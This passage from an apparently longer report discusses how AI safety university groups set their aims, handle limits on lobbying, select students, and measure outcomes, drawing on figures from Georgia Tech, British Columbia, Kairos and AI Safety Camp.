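By the founder's standard, the history student is informed if he can explain why some researchers expect people to lose control of advanced AI and why others doubt it. As a journalist, he also needs to know enough about how companies train and test their models to recognize a bad claim from either side, and asking him questions would show whether he meets both requirements.

### Limits on political activity

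Some people want groups to do more than inform students. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate and argues that additional effort now does more good through advocacy. Students can do some of that advocacy. For example, the Center for AI Policy's *Policy Advocacy Network* brought together 25 member organizations with over 150 students, who built demonstrations of AI's dangers and showed them to policymakers.

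Student groups can't always take part in politics or lobbying because of who funds them. An organizer warned in early 2025 that any group with money from Open Philanthropy had to stay out of both. Kairos, which now funds most of these groups, pays for those without a legal entity through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds and spends money on a project's behalf. That sponsor, BERI, is a US public charity, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

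Under American law, charities may not support candidates, but they may lobby up to a limit. Alliance for Justice's *Fiscal Sponsors and Advocacy* (2025) explains that fiscal sponsors have to stay within that limit when they support projects that lobby. According to Alliance for Justice's *Advocacy Activities for 501(c)(3) Public Charities*, foundations often forbid lobbying with their grants even though the law doesn't require it, and a charity that signs such an agreement has to keep to it. An organizer therefore needs to read the group's current agreement as well as the law.

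In tax law, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. A course on AI policy doesn't count, and answering a federal agency's request for comments generally doesn't either. In 2025, the same organizer recommended that students answer such requests to find out whether policy work suits them. The organizer was more wary of protests, because most campuses lean left and a successful student campaign could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause and reduce conservative support for it.

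Members can still call their senators as private citizens. But if a restricted grant paid for the food at a meeting, an organizer who shows a slide there with a senator's phone number and the bill to call about may well have broken the grant agreement.

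## How do the aims change a group's programs, and what do the results show?

A group's aim affects whom it admits, what it teaches, what it offers students afterward and how it judges its results each year. A group that mainly wants to train researchers can reasonably turn away students who have never written code, while a group that wants informed graduates has little reason to turn away anyone it has room for.

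| | Technical researchers | Policy professionals | Informed graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Selective, often with some machine learning experience | Selective, with an interest in government or law | Open, as far as space allows |
| Curriculum | Technical safety papers, some coding | AI law and institutions, plus the technical basics | The main arguments about AI risk, and how companies build and test models |
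| Follow-on programs | Coding workshops, research projects, SPAR, MATS | Memos, responses to government consultations, internships | Occasional talks and discussions |
| Main measure of success | Research placements that needed the group | Policy placements that needed the group | What people still understand, and use, years later |

Most groups combine features from these columns. The last row matters most, because an organizer who counts only one kind of result will tend to cut the activities that produce the others.

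The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) is an extreme case because its model counts only technical research. It estimated that spending $350,000 on a student group at a top university would produce about 50 extra years of technical research, each equal to a year's work by an average research scientist. The estimate was 980 years before the model adjusted for career stage, people leaving AI and the lower value of later research. Most of the inputs were quick guesses, but even with perfect inputs, the policy student in the legislator's office and the history student at the newspaper would add nothing to the total.

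### Whom to admit

In August 2024, about 15 organizers at a workshop voted on 21 claims about running a group. They voted 9 to 2 that intro fellowships should accept fewer than half of their applicants. They voted 9 to 3 against choosing talent over motivation, which would have meant, for example, rejecting a highly motivated student from a technical course for having no computer science background. They supported research projects after the intro course by only 7 to 5.

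So these organizers wanted to be selective, but not mainly about talent, which is a little surprising if the purpose is to find a few outstanding researchers. Perhaps they also valued people who would do work other than research, or doubted that they could recognize talent from an application.

A guide based on these votes and on the experience of 13 groups gives a confidence rating for each piece of advice, and the ratings don't always match the votes. It rates selective admissions "very confident", which fits the 9 to 2 majority, although only 11 people voted. But it also recommends choosing talent over motivation, which three-quarters of the voters had rejected, and hands-on work in intro courses, which had lost by 7 to 2.5. It rates both "uncertain", but a reader who skims the headings will come away with advice that most voters rejected. The organizers discussed the more controversial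 claims after voting, so some of them may have changed their minds.

There is also less evidence for selective admissions than the vote suggests. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, organizers of Yale's effective altruism group compared the interview rankings of people they admitted in 2019 and 2020 with how involved those people later became. The correlations for the four cohorts ranged from -0.23 to 0.10, where 1 would mean the interviewers had ranked everyone perfectly.

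The cohorts were so small that the comparison could have missed a fairly strong relationship, and it left out everyone Yale had rejected. A commenter compared this to professional basketball, where height doesn't predict players' pay very well even though teams are right to prefer tall players. Another effective altruism group, at the London School of Economics, found that group interviews did predict how well people took part in later discussions, but that most of its written criteria were useless.

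Choosing the most eager applicants has another drawback, since they are the most likely to find the field without help. A group with a spare facilitator probably gains more by opening another cohort than by spending more time on interviews, especially if it values informing graduates.

### Two years at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech's group has published figures on what happened as it added policy to a technical program. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025), by two of its organizers, Yixiong and Parv, reports over 160 applications in 2024–25 for a six-week technical course, which ran in 16 cohorts of six to eight students. Fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members, which would be about 25 people at most. But over 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members had taken the course.

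The group first directly involved public policy students and faculty when about a dozen members spent about three weeks answering two federal requests for comments on national AI plans. This led to a governance working group, and by the following year the group had a separate intro fellowship on policy.

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative gives these admissions figures for 2025–26, with those for the fall approximate:

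| Track and term | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, fall | 150 | 58 | 39% |
| Policy, fall | 94 | 22 | 23% |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 | 78% |
| Total | 359 | 169 | 47% |

Only 70 of the 169 were undergraduates, which fits the group's 2025 decision to put less into training them. Another 27 weren't students. The organizers believe they missed several great applicants in the fall for lack of space, and now recommend running more courses because selection is so unreliable.

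Technical cohorts ended at about 50% of their starting size and policy cohorts at about 85%. The governance courses at Harvard and MIT also kept more of their participants in 2022, so the difference may not be due to chance. In-person meetings don't explain it, since 62% of the technical places were in person, compared with 37% of the policy places. Tougher competition among policy applicants in the fall may have contributed, and technical material may be harder to keep up with.

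If everyone who was accepted turned up, about 63 technical and 37 policy participants were left at the end. The technical track had admitted three times as many people but finished with less than twice as many. The policy track's higher retention is a good reason to expand it if an organizer values informed graduates. An organizer who wants researchers might not mind losing half of a technical cohort, as long as the people most likely to become researchers stayed.

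Some participants in both tracks stopped doing the readings. The group is considering having people read during sessions, which organizers at the 2024 workshop had favored by 9 to 2. It is also changing the curriculum to spend more time on strategy and the reasons for working on AI safety, and less on technical papers. That should suit a future journalist better, although the group's organizers intend it to motivate people to work in the field.

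The follow-on programs for researchers did worse. About 40 people joined upskilling groups that worked through ARENA-style material, with mentors available on request, and only 2 still work with the university group. Some of the others may have learned what they wanted and left, so this figure is a better measure of membership than of skill. The organizers replaced the program with workshops of two to three hours.

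The University of British Columbia group had better attendance with the same curriculum. It accepted 15 of 26 applicants, who met for four hours every Thursday evening with dinner provided and a PhD student there to help. Few dropped out, but after seven weeks they were only halfway through the first chapter, because they met for half as long each week as some other groups and arrived tired from a day of lectures.

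Georgia Tech's organizers also proposed research projects, sorted students into teams and mentored them. They expect only 2 of the 6 projects to produce something publishable, and both took much longer than planned. Both students and organizers said they hadn't had enough time. At British Columbia, a few students were interested in optional projects over a mid-semester break, but nobody did one. These results support the position of the five organizers who voted against research projects, at least for groups without experienced researchers to supervise the work.

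More than 15 members of Georgia Tech's AI safety group got paid fellowships or full-time jobs after the previous year's report. They went to technical programs such as MATS and to policy employers such as the American Enterprise Institute and Georgia's House of Representatives. The group doesn't give separate totals for technical and policy placements, so readers can't compare the two.

### From 169 admissions to 15 placements

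Dividing 15 by 169 gives about 9%, but this is not a conversion rate, because some of the people placed may have taken the course in earlier years and some of those admitted in 2025–26 may find jobs later. Others who were placed were organizers. Parv, who helped write the 2025 report, went on to the Astra fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

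According to *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025), the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organizers' own. Running a group for two years is very different from taking a six-week course, so an organizer's later career is weak evidence that the course works. Georgia Tech's group also found that nearly all of its members who completed competitive fellowships, or seem likely to stay in AI safety, had shown an interest early on. Some of them would probably have found the field anyway.

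The figures can still help an organizer compare the value of informed graduates with that of placements. If all 15 placements came from the 169 people, and the other 154 all became informed graduates, each informed graduate would have to be worth 15/154, or about a tenth, of a placement for the two outcomes to have equal total value. At that value, placing one more student is worth about as much as informing ten.

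That calculation favors the course, because many people left before the end. If about 100 finished, including all 15 who were placed, the other 85 would each have to be worth nearly a fifth of a placement. If only 5 of the 15 needed the group's help, the figure falls to about a seventeenth. But some of the 85 would have learned about AI risk elsewhere, which would raise the figure again.

Nobody knows how valuable it is to inform a graduate who doesn't become a safety researcher, and the value must vary a great deal between a legislative aide and someone who never thinks about AI again. But organizers who call such graduates false positives implicitly put the value near zero, and a program built around them is justified only if the value is fairly high.

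### Did the course change anyone's plans?

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports one of the few attempts to measure a program's results. In the first and last sessions of their technical intro course, the British Columbia organizers asked participants whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Participants answered anonymously on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people to 3.69 among 16, and the median was 3.5 both times.

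The average could have risen without anyone changing their mind, simply because less committed people left. An average of 3.41 from 22 people means their answers added up to 75, and an average of 3.69 from 16 people means a total of 59. If those 16 were all among the original 22 and answered exactly as before, the six who left had a combined score of 16, or about 2.7 each.

The medians make it unlikely that this is the full explanation. With an even number of people, a median of 3.5 means that exactly half answered 4 or 5. Three of the six leavers must therefore have agreed with the statement, and at least two of the other three would have had to disagree strongly. Some unenthusiastic people probably left, and a few others became slightly keener. Josh, the co-founder who reported the survey, also saw little sign while teaching that people were changing their plans. He had expected strong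 arguments to be enough to redirect many students.

The organizers know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that the group influenced at least some of them. Their original target was at least four people working in the field *because of* the group, so they can't conclude from this count that they met it. One attendee, who had met an organizer at a dance class, already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He later got into MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, and the group may have helped him.

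The British Columbia group also had trouble deciding what to inform people about. Its founders defined AI safety broadly, including bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction. This probably helped attract students on a campus where many cared about fairness and discrimination. But the founders described a tug-of-war between the members who cared most about extinction, who were always outnumbered, and the others, most of whom wanted to talk more about present-day harms.

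They later focused the programs on extreme risks but did not know how well members liked the change. They advise new groups to start small and establish a focus on catastrophic risks before expanding. A group that wants informed graduates could reasonably keep the broader definition, but it would have to set aside time for catastrophic risks, or members could easily avoid the subject.

### How many would have got there anyway?

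Kairos has a much larger count. In 2026 it identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. It had an AI agent search for the current jobs of all past participants, then checked each person by hand. Kairos calls the count conservative because it included only jobs at organizations it considered committed to AI safety or policy.

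The count covers all of Kairos' programs, including SPAR, so it doesn't show how many of the 80 came through a university group. The programs' counterfactual effect is even harder to estimate. Kairos believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these careers. It points out that many of the 80 had taken part in no other AI safety programs, and that it surveys people before and after its own. However, someone who would have joined another program if Kairos had turned them down would look the same in its records as someone who wouldn't have. And when a research job attracts dozens of qualified applicants, the employer might otherwise have hired someone nearly as good.

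An assessment of another program shows that results can depend heavily on which participants are counted. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) studied a program that puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, and Yagudin had attended the camp. Of the 101 former participants that Holton and Yagudin looked up, 21 (20.8%) had published on AI for the first time since the camp, not counting their camp projects. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left 8 (7.9% of the 101).

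Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp. Of the 24 who replied, four (16.7%) thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the share would be 4 of 249, or 1.6%. The highest estimate for this program is 13 times the lowest. Holton and Yagudin settled on an estimate of 5–10%.

If a similar check removed the same share of people from the other counts, Kairos' 80 would fall to about 30 and Georgia Tech's 15 to about 6. These figures are only illustrative, and the check is crude, because a program can redirect an experienced machine learning researcher who would otherwise have worked on something else.

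### What a group could measure

To measure how well it trains future researchers, a group could ask every applicant what they already know about AI safety, what they have applied for and what they plan to do. It could then look up the same applicants one and two years after the course, and report the results for organizers separately. It should count people rather than offers, because counting each acceptance as a success could easily count the same student twice. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the profiles of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine advanced fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship.

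Admitting applicants by lottery would give the best evidence of a program's counterfactual effect. If organizers have 30 places and 60 applicants they can't rank, they could draw lots and track both the people admitted and the people turned away. Georgia Tech turned away about 164 applications in the fall of 2025. One group's results would be too few to show much, since the difference might be two placements against one, but 20 groups could pool theirs.

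Kairos is well placed to organize this. It is already testing Talent Commons, a database of program participants and job applicants, which it hopes will also help track what programs achieve. People can opt out, and the database will probably miss most who never look for a job in the field.

Policy careers take longer, so a group also needs earlier signs of progress. It could count government internships and memos that an outside editor agreed to publish. The memo count would be a harder test than the George Washington group's target for published papers. A year later, the group could ask whether the student's employer gives them work on AI, since a job in a legislator's office is less useful if the student works only on other issues, such as farm subsidies.

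A group that aims to inform graduates should mainly test their understanding. Before the course, participants could spend ten minutes explaining both sides of the argument about losing control of AI, then find the mistake in a news story about a new model. They would repeat the test with new examples at the end of the course and again a year later. Someone from another group should mark the answers without knowing when each was written. Applicants who lost the lottery could take the test too, for comparison, since people now learn a lot about AI without joining a club.

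If participants put the same made-up code word on each form, organizers can match each person's answers without knowing who gave them. British Columbia could then have seen whether the 16 people at its last session had changed their minds. Organizers should also write to everyone who stops coming, ask why, and invite them to take the later tests. A year or two after the course, they could ask all participants to describe a specific time they used what they had learned. The history student might describe a story about AI that he decided not to run, or he might have no example.
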